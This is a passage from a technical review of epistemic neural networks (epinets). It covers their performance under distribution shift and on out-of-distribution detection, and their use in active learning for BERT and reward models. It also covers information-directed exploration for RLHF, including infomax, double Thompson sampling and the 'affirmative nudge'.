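| Measure | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
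|---|---|---|
| Classification | About the same | About the same |
| Calibration error | Better | Slightly better |
| Marginal loss | Slightly better | No better |
| Joint loss, ten labels | Much better | Much better |

On ImageNet-A, a somewhat larger ResNet improved the marginal loss as much as the epinet did. The ensembles were less competitive. Adding particles did not raise their accuracy on ImageNet-A, perhaps because its images were chosen for being misclassified by one ResNet-50, and an ensemble of thirty misclassifies them too. On ImageNet-C, adding particles increased the ensembles' calibration error.

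Accuracy on ImageNet-A stayed below 10 percent even with an epinet. The models gave their chosen labels an average probability of 34 to 42 percent, which Lu and colleagues call reasonable. They have a point, since fewer than 5 percent of the images led to a wrong answer with more than 95 percent confidence. But the models were still far too confident, because an average confidence of at least 34 percent with an accuracy below 10 percent implies a calibration error of at least 0.24.

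The joint loss can improve greatly even when the model still can't recognise the picture. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 5 percent. If it treats ten copies of the picture as independent, its joint loss is 30 nats. If instead one index in twenty gives the correct label with certainty and the others give it no probability, the marginal prediction is still 5 percent, but the joint loss on the ten copies is only 3 nats. The second model is no better at naming the object, but it represents the fact that seeing the label of one copy would reveal the label of the rest, which is useful to someone deciding what data to collect next.

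The same arithmetic shows why large joint gains under shift need careful interpretation. The worse a model's marginal predictions are, the more it lowers its joint loss by predicting that copies of an input share a label. Difficult images therefore increase the epinet's advantage on dyadic batches even if it represents its epistemic uncertainty no better than on ordinary images.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether adjustments made on familiar data help on shifted data. Multiplying the logits by a constant after training had improved the epinet's scores on ImageNet. The same constants made all models worse on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-C, they made the ResNets and epinets worse and helped only ensembles of more than three particles. Tuning on familiar images can therefore worsen predictions on shifted images, where uncertainty matters most.

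The researchers conclude that epinets "are far from the complete solution" to distribution shift. They think a model needs a stronger prior, and suggest providing it by altering the training images or the features inside the network. They tested only one trained copy of each model, so they could not tell how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

### Recognising what does not belong

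ImageNet-O tests whether a model can detect pictures that show none of the classes it has learned. Lu and colleagues ranked the pictures by the highest probability the model gave to any class, and treated those with the lowest values as the most likely to be unfamiliar. The epinets did better than the plain ResNets, which did better than the ensembles, but even the epinets were not much better than random guessing. The plain ResNets and the ensembles were more confident about the unfamiliar pictures than about the familiar ones.

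This ranking uses only marginal predictions, which average over the index, so it doesn't reflect how much the output varies from one index to another. A picture could rank the same whether the epinet gave one class 90 percent under every index, or nearly 100 percent under most indices and very little under the rest, averaging 90 percent. The poor result on ImageNet-O is therefore a failure of the epinet's averaged predictions, and the variation between indices might have contained a better signal.

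Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, used that variation. The measure was mutual information: the entropy (average unpredictability) of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions for each index. It is zero when all indices agree. For the toy network with two hypotheses, it is 0.693 − 0.365 = 0.328 nats. Ray trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, sampled 20 indices for the epinet, and tested whether each method could pick out street-view house numbers, objects from 50 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes, and random noise. The scores are the probability that a random foreign image looks more suspicious to the method than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance:

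| Method | House numbers | Unrelated objects | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Epinet | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.900 | 0.875 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |

The epinet improved the average by less than one percentage point over the plain network, and it was slightly worse at recognising pure noise. The nearest-neighbours method, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, outperformed the epinet almost entirely because of its results on noise. It uses the last-layer features of an ordinary ResNet-18, so such features can evidently be used to distinguish noise from the training data. Lost features are therefore unlikely to fully explain the epinet's poor result on noise. The epinet's random prior may vary too little on such inputs.

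Ray's method averaged 0.948, but Ray trained it on examples of house numbers and noise, an advantage the others lacked. The smaller differences in the table are also uncertain because Ray trained most of the methods only once. In addition, the plain network reached 87 percent accuracy while the ensemble reached 95. Averaging five networks rarely helps that much, so some of the models may have stopped training too early.

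### On a pretrained transformer

In *LoRA-Ensemble*, Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) tested an epinet on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They took a model with about 87 million weights pretrained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-100. Their own method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and adds small trained matrices to them. This lets an ensemble share one large network, with a separate set of small matrices for each particle.

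The last two columns below show how well each method distinguished CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images and house numbers, on the same scale as Ray's results but using the highest class probability:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Marginal loss | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.6% | 0.145 | 1.181 | 0.756 | 0.764 |
| Epinet | 79.7% | 0.128 | 1.016 | 0.774 | 0.786 |
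| Ensemble of 16 | 79.8% | 0.100 | 0.745 | 0.790 | 0.748 |
| Single network with LoRA | 79.6% | 0.014 | 0.671 | 0.800 | 0.859 |
| LoRA ensemble of 16 | 82.5% | 0.035 | 0.587 | 0.821 | 0.899 |

The epinet improved on the single network on every measure and nearly matched the full ensemble's accuracy. But a single network with LoRA, which has no added mechanism for estimating uncertainty, was much better calibrated than the epinet and better at detecting unfamiliar images. The practical gain from the epinet was small. With a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images, the epinet model also accepted 63 percent of the unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images, compared with 65 percent for the single network and 54 percent for the LoRA ensemble.

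The result is weaker evidence about the original epinet design than the label suggests, because Mühlematter and colleagues changed that design. They used sixteen epinets side by side, each with its own prior network and one sampled index, instead of one epinet with 1,000 indices. The priors took only the transformer's features as input, not the image. They also trained the transformer along with the epinets, whereas Osband and colleagues had frozen their ResNets.

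This last difference may explain much of the gap. The sixteen epinets together have about 8 million trainable weights, close to the LoRA ensemble's 10.7 million, so their size is probably not the cause. The single network with all its weights trained was badly overconfident, and the epinet model was too, though somewhat less so. An epinet on top of a frozen or LoRA-adapted transformer might do much better, but Mühlematter and colleagues did not try one.

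Both independent comparisons broadly support Osband and colleagues' finding that an epinet does little to improve marginal predictions, although the gains were somewhat larger than in the original experiments. Neither comparison measured joint loss, so neither tested the epinet's main claimed advantage. Mühlematter and colleagues' published code draws a separate index for each image by default. This does not hurt marginal scores, but it would remove much of the dependence between labels that a joint prediction needs.

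## Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, a model chooses which examples people label, so that it can reach a given accuracy with fewer labels. An epinet should help, because its output should vary most between indices on the examples where the model has most left to learn. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues used an epinet to halve the number of labels that BERT, a language model from 2018, needed to reach its usual accuracy. Other experiments have found smaller savings or none. Some researchers also doubt that a model's epistemic uncertainty about an example is the right basis for deciding whether to label it.

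### Scoring the candidates

Osband and colleagues train the model in small steps, each of which works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of candidate inputs at random from the training set.
2. Score each candidate with a priority function, which uses the model's current predictions but no labels.
3. Keep the few candidates with the highest scores.
4. Pay for the labels of any that have not come up before.
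5. Adjust the weights to reduce the log loss on these examples, using several sampled indices.

A label is free once someone has paid for it, so a step that keeps four examples costs between zero and four new labels.

They compared four priority functions and random selection. Let p_z(c) be the probability of class c at index z, and let p(c), the marginal prediction, be its average over all indices. The entropy is H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

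| Priority | Score for an input |
|---|---|
| Entropy | H(p) |
| Margin | p(second most probable class) − p(most probable class) |
| BALD | H(p) − average over z of H(p_z) |
| Variance | Sum over classes of the average over z of (p_z(c) − p(c))² |

BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) is the same mutual information that Ray used to detect unfamiliar images. Entropy and margin need only marginal predictions, while BALD and variance need separate predictions for each index.

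Suppose a model has two equally likely indices and three unlabelled inputs, each with two possible labels. The even swing below is the toy network with two hypotheses:

| Input | Label 1 at z = +1 | Label 1 at z = −1 | Entropy | Margin | BALD | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even swing | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Uneven swing | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.61 | −0.40 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

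Both indices give the ambiguous input a 50 percent chance of label 1, so its label can't show which index is closer to the truth. Entropy and margin still rank it level with the even swing and above the uneven one, while BALD scores it zero.

The variance score depends only on a joint prediction for two labels of the same input. It equals the probability that the labels agree minus the probability that they would agree if they were independent. For the even swing, the score is 0.79 − 0.50 = 0.29.

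Rearranging the BALD formula shows that entropy is BALD plus the average entropy at a single index. An entropy score therefore rises as much with ambiguity as with epistemic uncertainty. How badly it performs depends on how much ambiguity the data contain.

### A small test with artificial data

Osband and colleagues began with a two-class problem from the Neural Testbed, with ten input dimensions, 200 training examples and 1,000 test examples. They averaged the results over ten random versions. At each step, the model scored all 200 examples and trained on the one with the best score.

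Their baseline was an ordinary network trained on random subsets of 1 to 100 percent of the data. For each subset size, they picked the learning rate, batch size, weight penalty and stopping point that worked best in hindsight. They intended this as an upper limit on what training without prioritisation could achieve.

The epinet matched the baseline with far fewer labels and did equally well with BALD and variance. Entropy and margin did significantly worse, with or without an epinet. Entropy should do badly here because some of the testbed's examples really are ambiguous. When all methods used the variance priority, the epinet did better than an ensemble, which did better than dropout.

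### Halving BERT's labels

BERT has just over 100 million parameters, which was small even in 2022, when the largest language models had more than a trillion. Osband and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on the eight classification tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. The largest task is MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. At each step, they drew 40 candidate examples, kept four and sampled ten indices. They tuned each method on MNLI and reused the settings for the other tasks, but tuned the baseline separately for every task and amount of data.

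On MNLI, the epinet with the variance priority matched the baseline's full-data accuracy with half the labels and ended with higher accuracy. The average saving across all eight tasks, with three runs each, was also about half. BALD and variance again gave nearly the same results. The method saves only labels, since BERT has to process 40 inputs for every four it learns from.

The extra network alone does not explain the gain. An epinet trained on randomly chosen examples did much worse, and on many tasks it never reached the baseline's final accuracy. When Osband and colleagues gave an epinet the baseline's full tuning and random subsets, they found it essentially indistinguishable from plain BERT.

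The results for entropy and margin are harder to interpret. With plain BERT on MNLI, these priorities sometimes sped up early learning, but the error then levelled off at a higher value at all three learning rates the researchers tried. The researchers counted this as needing infinitely many labels, which excluded both priorities from the overall average, although both reduced the number of labels needed by a reasonable amount on other tasks. With an epinet attached, entropy and margin also beat the baseline on MNLI, and variance did better still.

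Osband and colleagues' explanations of the two outcomes do not fit together well. They suggest that plain BERT with entropy or margin levels off because these priorities pick noisy examples. But they also say that the epinet does well with the same priorities because MNLI is a fixed dataset without noisy labels, so an input with high marginal uncertainty usually has high epistemic uncertainty too. If MNLI has so little noise, noise can hardly be the main problem for plain BERT. It may matter more that an epinet's prediction, unlike plain BERT's, averages over indices that can disagree, and this disagreement raises the entropy of the examples that BALD would choose.

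Ensembles and dropout also substantially reduced the number of labels needed across GLUE, though the epinet did better on MNLI. An ensemble of ten worked best, and increasing it to 30 did not help, perhaps because each training step sampled only ten indices. Of the five dropout rates tried, only 0.1 matched the baseline on MNLI in all three runs. The epinet's main advantage over these two methods is therefore that it needs less computation, because it does not have to rerun BERT for each sampled prediction.

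### Why ensembles failed on human preferences

Earlier the same year, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reported that active learning with ensembles did not help. Irving co-wrote both papers. The earlier study examined reward models, which learn from human choices between responses and then score new ones. The responses in this study were summaries of Reddit posts.

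Each particle in the ensemble started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with 417 million parameters and a new, randomly initialised last layer. Gleave and Irving then fine-tuned the whole network, leaving out a random half of the data for each particle. At each step the ensemble considered 16 comparisons and requested a human label for one, up to a total of 4,096 labels from a pool of 92,858. They tried four ways of choosing:

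- at random;
- the comparison with the probability closest to 50 percent;
- the comparison on which the particles' probabilities varied most;
- Thompson sampling, where a randomly drawn particle takes the comparison for which it predicts the highest reward.

Over five runs, none of the other three was significantly better than random choice.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the comparisons and used it in place of the human raters, so they knew the true probability of every label. They then checked whether the ensemble's particles disagreed most where its predictions were most wrong. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three particles and at most 0.36 with 42, which by their estimate accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in error. The averaged predictions were still well calibrated, so good marginal predictions did not ensure that disagreement within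 the ensemble would identify the comparisons it could still learn from.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the particles were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels only if the particles stay close to that model, which limits how much their predictions can differ. They suggested pretraining several smaller models instead, or finding a method that works despite the lack of diversity. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues later divided epistemic uncertainty into a part that ensembles can detect and a part they cannot. Their estimates suggest that the detectable share grows with model size, which is consistent with the modest rise in correlation that Gleave and Irving saw in larger models.

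Osband and colleagues present the epinet as a more effective approach, but their results also count against similarity as a full explanation. Their GLUE ensembles all started from one pretrained BERT too, yet still reduced the number of labels needed.

The task may explain much of the difference. Even after training on every comparison, the 417-million-parameter reward model agreed with human raters only 62 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so any selection method had little room to stand out. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that random selection may be hard to beat on such a narrow task, and that writing new pairs of summaries might have given more informative comparisons than choosing from a fixed pool. Neither paper tested its method on the other's task. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a more recent test on human preferences, also found little or no benefit from active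 selection in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### Four languages with less data

BERT is still in use for languages that have few alternatives. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* tested active learning, with and without an epinet, on judging whether a text is positive or negative. The researchers also tried grouping similar texts and sampling from each group, and varying the number of examples added in each pass through the data. The scores below are F1, which combines the rates of false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100:

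| Language | Examples | Plain BERT | Best active learning | Data used by the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak | 30,000 | 71.0 | 71.8 | 99% |
| Maltese | 851 | 82.1 | 86.1 | 72% |
| Icelandic | 25,000 | 77.9 | 80.1 | 93% |
| Turkish | 25,000 | 91.1 | 92.2 | 82% |

All the gains except the Slovak one were statistically significant. But each comparison is between plain BERT and the best of many configurations, each run only three times, and picking the best one exaggerates the benefit. The Maltese test set has about 170 texts, so four points is about seven texts.

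Epistemic uncertainty made little difference when results were averaged over all the configurations. F1 was 2.3 percent higher than with plain BERT, whether examples were chosen by BALD, entropy or variance. BALD used 88 percent of the data and entropy used 92 percent. Configurations with an epinet gained 2.4 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for those without.

These savings are much smaller than the 50 percent that Osband and colleagues found, partly because the basic schedule labelled 75 percent of the examples in its first pass and so could not have shown a saving that large.

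### Newer tests, and larger models

*Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) surveyed researchers in language processing. Respondents expected active learning to remain relevant but named uncertain savings as an obstacle to using it. Respondents to a similar survey more than 15 years earlier had named the same obstacle.

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent evidence from a larger model. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters, which reads images and text, to match plots of functions to their equations. They trained it with LoRA, the small added matrices that Mühlematter and colleagues had used for their ensemble. They started with ten labelled examples, added ten more each round and restarted the fine-tuning from scratch each time. They chose examples by entropy for ordinary adapters, and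 by BALD for ensembles, dropout and several methods that put probability distributions over the adapter's weights. Every method that used BALD, except one based on the Laplace approximation, had a lower log loss than the ordinary adapters.

This experiment changed the model and the priority function together, so it doesn't show that BALD chose better examples. In a separate test without example selection, Samplawski and colleagues found that the Bayesian adapters made better probability estimates when training data were scarce, but that this advantage disappeared with more data. Those better estimates could also explain the lower loss in active learning. Their benchmark did not include an epinet, and its sampling methods ran the whole model ten times for each prediction.

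*probly* (2026), a software library with its own benchmark, reports much less favourable results. On tabular data, most uncertainty methods did not beat an ordinary model that chose examples at random, and none beat one that chose them by margin. Scores that combined both kinds of uncertainty consistently did better than purely epistemic ones. The proposed explanation is that ambiguous examples tend to lie near the boundary between classes, where labels help locate it.

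An experiment in *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) suggests that poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty are part of the problem. It used an image task designed so that this uncertainty could be calculated exactly. Selecting examples by the exact value took 47.8 percent fewer labels than selecting by entropy to reach the same intermediate accuracy. Knowing the epistemic uncertainty can therefore greatly reduce the number of labels needed when labels are noisy, but in practice it can only be estimated, and the estimates may be too poor to beat selecting by a simple margin.

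### Whether a label helps elsewhere

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best single example to label is the one that most reduces the retrained model's error over all inputs. Even with better estimates, BALD could choose an example that resembles nothing the model will ever have to classify, because it measures only what the model does not know about that example.

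*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which measurements provide a lot of information about a function but little about the values to be predicted. The task is to predict a smooth random function at inputs between 0 and 1, but the measurements are taken at M, 2M and so on up to M². As M grows, the total information the measurements give about the function grows without limit, while the information they give about its values between inputs 0 and 1 falls to zero. BALD would still rank these measurements very highly.

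Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It measures how much the label y of a candidate x is expected to reveal about the label y* of a target input x*, drawn at random from the inputs that matter:

EPIG(x) = average over x* of d_KL[ P(y, y*) ‖ P(y) × P(y*) ]

P(y, y*) is a joint prediction of order 2 for two different inputs, and the KL divergence measures how far it is from the product of the marginal predictions.

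Suppose two film reviews are candidates for labelling, and a classifier's prediction for each swings between 0.88 and 0.12 depending on the index. One review contains a slang word that is common in the reviews the classifier will be used on. The other is in a dialect that none of those reviews use. BALD gives both a score of 0.33 nats. If the prediction for a target review swings together with the one for the slang review, the four combinations of their labels have probabilities of 0.395, 0.105, 0.105 and 0.395, where independence would give 0.25 each. The divergence from independence is 0.18 nats. The dialect review's label is independent of every target label, so its EPIG is zero.

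This method doesn't work with a conventional network, because the network's joint prediction is always the product of its marginals, so every candidate scores zero. It also doesn't work with the rule that gives all copies of an image the same label, even though that rule scores well on dyadic batches.

In classification, the example with the highest EPIG is the one whose label should, by the model's own estimate, most reduce its future log loss. This is close to the ideal that Paplhám and colleagues describe, provided the model's joint predictions are right. Older methods with the same aim had to update the model for every possible label of every candidate. EPIG needs only K sampled models and M target inputs, but its computation per candidate grows with K × M, compared with K for BALD.

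Bickford Smith and colleagues compared the two scores on several problems:

- On a two-dimensional problem with 100,000 unlabelled points and a budget of 50 labels, BALD chose points at the extremes and did far worse than random selection. EPIG handled the large pool well.
- On three standard datasets (telescope readings, satellite images and speech), EPIG matched or beat BALD with both random forests and dropout networks.
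- On handwritten digits, EPIG beat both BALD and random selection. The gap was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s and the pool contained all ten digits, so that most labels were irrelevant.

EPIG kept its advantage on the digits even when the researchers drew the target inputs from the pool without knowing which ones mattered. All the models were small and trained from scratch, so the results do not show how well EPIG would work with a large pretrained model and an epinet.

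*When, Where, How* (2026) applies the idea to a pretrained model for tabular data that learns from examples in its input without changing its weights. The method adds a candidate to the input with each possible label in turn, and measures how much the predictions for the target inputs change. Multiplying the probability of the candidate's label by the new prediction for the target gives the joint prediction that EPIG needs, without an ensemble or an epinet.

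### Choosing several examples at once

Asking people for one label at a time is usually impractical, so developers select examples in batches. If they take the examples with the highest BALD scores, they may get several that would teach the model the same thing. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) found that such batches were redundant and sometimes worse than random ones. Its method scores the whole batch by the mutual information between all its labels, taken jointly, and the model's parameters. It builds the batch one example at a time, which guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible score.

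For two copies of the even swing, the BALD scores add up to 0.66 nats, but the two labels together provide only 0.48. The second label adds 0.15 nats, less than half as much as the first. The scores for ten copies would add up to 3.28 nats, but a model with two equally likely hypotheses can learn at most 0.69 nats about which is right.

*Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proves that the excess in the summed scores equals the total correlation of the batch. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal used the same quantity to explain why random test batches reveal so little. For the two copies, the total correlation is 0.18 nats, as in the slang example. Dependence between labels therefore makes an example more valuable when the other label belongs to a future input, but less valuable when it is already in the batch.

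The BERT experiments selected the four candidates with the highest individual scores from a pool of 40, without accounting for overlap between them. The overlap was probably small because the 40 were drawn at random from a large dataset. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) extends EPIG to batches by sampling possible labels for the examples already chosen. For human preferences, *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) scores comparisons by how much small networks on top of a frozen language model disagree. It adds a second score that favours variety, because disagreement alone tended to select redundant comparisons.

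## Exploration, from bandits to human feedback for language models

In active learning, every label requires the same resources and the only aim is to learn from it, whereas a bandit player also earns rewards along the way. Wen and colleagues' regret bound has conditions too strict to settle whether ordinary networks explore better when their joint predictions improve, but in small simulated problems they do. The largest claimed benefits are for language models that learn from human preferences. Researchers at Google DeepMind report needing a tenth of the usual feedback or less, although their feedback came from another model instead of people.

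### Joint loss and regret

Osband and colleagues built bandit problems from the Neural Testbed's random networks. In the largest version, a player has 50,000 turns and 1,000 possible actions, each described by 50 random numbers. A random network turns these numbers into the action's probability of earning one point. Because the same network sets the probabilities for all the actions, the result of one action gives information about others.

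Every player uses Thompson sampling, drawing one model (such as a particle or a random dropout pattern) from its own method on each turn. A plain network gives the same model at every draw, so its player always takes the action that currently looks best. Osband and colleagues compared six of the seven testbed methods, leaving out MCMC because it would have needed several orders of magnitude too much computation.

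Methods with a lower joint loss on the testbed had lower total regret, while marginal loss had no significant correlation with regret. The pattern was the same with 2 and 10 input dimensions. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, ran a similar test with 100 dimensions and included the epinet. These were the correlations with regret:

| Loss on the testbed | Correlation with regret | 90 percent interval |
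|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.01 | −0.23 to 0.21 |
| Joint, τ = 10 | 0.73 | 0.65 to 0.81 |

The correlation of 0.73 means that joint loss accounts for about half (0.53) of the variation in regret. The epinet had the lowest regret at every stage of learning, and it beat large ensembles with orders of magnitude less computation.

The contrast between the two correlations is limited evidence because tuning had left the methods with almost identical marginal losses. Marginal loss therefore had little variation that could correlate with anything. The experiment shows that joint loss separates methods that explore well from those that explore badly when their marginal predictions are about equally good, but not that marginal predictions are unimportant.

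The interval around 0.73 is also narrower than the evidence justifies. The data points are repeated runs of only six methods, and the three with the best joint predictions (the epinet, the hypermodel and the ensemble with prior networks) all include a random prior. For the epinet and the ensemble, the researchers drew the prior networks from the same distribution as the networks that set the rewards. Joint loss may therefore predict regret partly because both reflect how well a method's prior suits the problem.

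### Rewards that arrive late

The same paper also used bsuite, a second set of tasks that does not have this problem. These are small reinforcement learning tasks, where an action affects later situations as well as the immediate reward. Researchers designed each task to test one ability, such as exploration, memory or coping with noise, and none comes from a random network.

For these tasks, the network estimates the total future reward from each available action. The player draws an epistemic index at the start of each episode and, until the episode ends, takes the action with the highest estimate under that index. As in a joint prediction, using one index throughout means that all the estimates belong to a single hypothesis.

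Keeping one index for a whole episode helps most clearly in DeepSea, where the player must find the one sequence of left and right moves that earns a reward, as in the task used to test prior networks. A player who moves at random completes a sequence of 30 correct moves about once in a billion episodes. Redrawing the index at every step would be much like moving at random, because it would mix moves from different plans. A player who keeps one index follows a single plan to its end and can rule it out if it fails.

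Only the epinet and the ensemble with prior networks consistently solved large versions of DeepSea. The hypermodel explored better than a plain network but failed on the hardest versions, and ordinary ensembles and dropout did no better than a single network. Across the whole collection, the epinet performed about as well as large ensembles, again with orders of magnitude less computation. Joint loss on the testbed also predicted these results, while marginal loss was not strongly related to them.

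The scale of the prior network was again a weak point, because the best scale depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks. Osband and colleagues therefore had each agent with a prior act at random for 100 steps, then used the data to rescale the prior. The epinet still handled changes in reward size less well than other methods.

These problems are small enough that repeating all the experiments costs less than ten dollars of cloud computing, so the results are only indirect evidence about language models.

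### Learning from human choices

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a pretrained language model into a useful assistant:

1. The language model writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. A reward model, which gives a score to any response, learns to predict such choices.
4. The developer trains the language model to write responses with higher scores.

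The reward model converts the scores r₁ and r₂ of two responses into a choice probability with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first response chosen) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50 percent chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring response has a 73 percent chance if the scores differ by 1, and a 95 percent chance if they differ by 3. Training minimises the log loss on one choice at a time, so the reward model learns from marginal predictions, as an epinet does.

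In the usual procedure, called passive exploration, the two responses are random samples from the language model. Gleave and Irving had found no benefit from choosing among ready-made pairs of summaries, and thought that writing new pairs might work better. DeepMind's experiments come close to that suggestion, since the language model writes many candidate responses to each prompt and an algorithm chooses which two to compare.

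### Four ways to pick a pair

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had the small language model Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each prompt drawn from a public set of requests for help collected by the AI company Anthropic. The reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 128 units that took Nano's last-layer features as input. Its epistemic version consisted of ten such networks, each pulled towards its own random starting weights during training. This ensemble is an ENN but not an epinet.

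They compared four rules for picking the pair:

| Rule | The two responses | Needs an ENN |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Two random responses | No |
| Boltzmann | Random, but favouring high predicted rewards | No |
| Infomax | The pair whose choice probability varies most with the index | Yes |
| Double Thompson sampling | The best response under one random index and the best under another | Yes |

Double Thompson sampling draws again if both indices pick the same response. After 30 failed attempts, it picks the second response at random.

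The variance that infomax uses is half the variance score from active learning, so it too depends only on a joint prediction of order 2. Infomax therefore selects the pair where one rater's choice would reveal the most about another's.

That information may not be useful. Suppose a prompt has two good responses with rewards of 2 and 1, and two bad ones with rewards of −1 and −4. Under the reward model, either response in each pair could be the better one, and the two uncertainties are unrelated. The choice probability is either 0.73 or 0.27 for the good pair, and either 0.95 or 0.05 for the bad pair. Infomax selects the bad pair for feedback because its probability varies more. Double Thompson sampling selects the good pair because the best response is in that pair under any index.

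### What the rules saved

Dwaracherla and colleagues used a reward model based on Gemini Pro, a much larger model than Nano, in place of human raters. They trained it on real human choices, and it agreed with people in about 75 percent of held-out comparisons. For each pair of responses, it calculated the probability of choosing each one and drew a choice at random using those probabilities. Two draws for the same pair matched only 62 percent of the time on average. The researchers intended this noise to represent disagreement between raters.

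They measured progress by a win rate. For each of 2,048 new prompts, Nano generated 100 responses and the learned reward model selected the best. The simulator then gave the probability that a rater would prefer this response to a single response from Nano. Nano did not change during the experiment.

Double Thompson sampling did best over five runs. It matched the win rate that passive exploration reached after 30,000 queries with about a tenth as many. Boltzmann was the best of the rules that don't use uncertainty estimates, but it did much worse than double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling.

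One prompt illustrates how uncertainty estimates helped. The simulator preferred one of two responses with a probability of 57.5 percent. After 40,000 queries, the reward model trained with Boltzmann exploration favoured the wrong response. The model trained with double Thompson sampling had also favoured it at times, but its uncertainty range always included the possibility that the other response was better, and its prediction eventually became correct.

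Infomax and double Thompson sampling used the same kind of ENN, so the gap between them comes mainly from how they used it. Good joint predictions don't guarantee efficient exploration if the player asks about things that don't affect its decisions. Li and Yan (2025) reach a similar conclusion from theory in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, where they propose directing queries at the reward differences that matter most for improving the language model. For a simplified problem with a fixed list of possible responses, they prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

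Dwaracherla and colleagues checked the reward models' predictions too. After 40,000 queries, the single network and the ensemble had similar marginal losses, but the ensemble had a much lower joint loss on dyadic batches. The simulator provides a probability for each choice instead of one fixed label, so a model should be less able than in the image tests to score well by assuming that all copies of an input share a label. But the test compared only two reward models, too few to tell whether joint loss predicts query savings as it predicts regret in the bandit.

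The tenfold figure may be too high. All the win rates levelled off, and near a plateau a small difference in win rate corresponds to a large difference in queries. Keeping only the latest 3,200 choices for training may have made the plateau worse. After 30,000 queries, a passive learner was training on 11 percent of the choices it had collected. The other learners had the same limit, but a passive learner that kept all its choices might have needed fewer queries to reach the same level.

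### Training the language model at the same time

In the 2024 experiments, only the reward model learned. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also trained the language model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. It had already learned from examples of good responses but not from human feedback. The simulator was now a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The 200,000 training prompts came from an internal Google collection and covered writing, coding, mathematics, summarisation and other tasks.

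The researchers compared four procedures:

| Procedure | Source of the responses | Pair compared |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model throughout | Two random samples |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 choices | Two random samples |
| Online | A model updated after every 64 choices | Two random responses out of sixteen |
| Information-directed | A model updated after every 64 choices | The most informative pair out of sixteen |

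The information-directed procedure uses the infomax rule. Its reward model is a copy of Gemma with one main head, which is a small network, and 100 further heads for estimating uncertainty. Each further head consists of a trainable network and a prior network. This ENN is again an ensemble, but its members share almost all of their weights. Asghari and colleagues put the extra parameters at well under 5 percent of the total.

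Each round has five steps:

1. The language model writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. Each of the 100 heads gives a choice probability for all 120 possible pairs of responses to a prompt.
3. The algorithm sends the simulator the pair for which these probabilities vary most.
4. The main head and the copy of Gemma beneath it learn from the simulator's choice, and then the 100 heads learn from it without changing the layers they share.
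5. The language model learns to write responses that the main head scores highly.

The researchers measured the win rate on 1,000 new prompts as the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained model's answer to the original model's. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed procedure matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. It saves labels but not computation, because the language model writes sixteen responses for every pair the simulator judges.

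### A small push that prevents collapse

Much of this improvement comes from preventing collapse, which has nothing to do with uncertainty. Models trained with earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Developers could return to an earlier version or train more slowly, but in Asghari and colleagues' tests both remedies led to lower win rates than their own solution, an "affirmative nudge".

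When the language model learns from a response, the strength and direction of the change depend on a signal:

signal = p − ½ + ε

Here p is the probability that the response would win against the other one in its pair, and ε is the nudge, a small positive constant. Suppose p is 0.7 for one response and therefore 0.3 for the other. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2, so training pushes the model towards the first response and away from the second with equal strength. With a nudge of 0.05, for example, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15.

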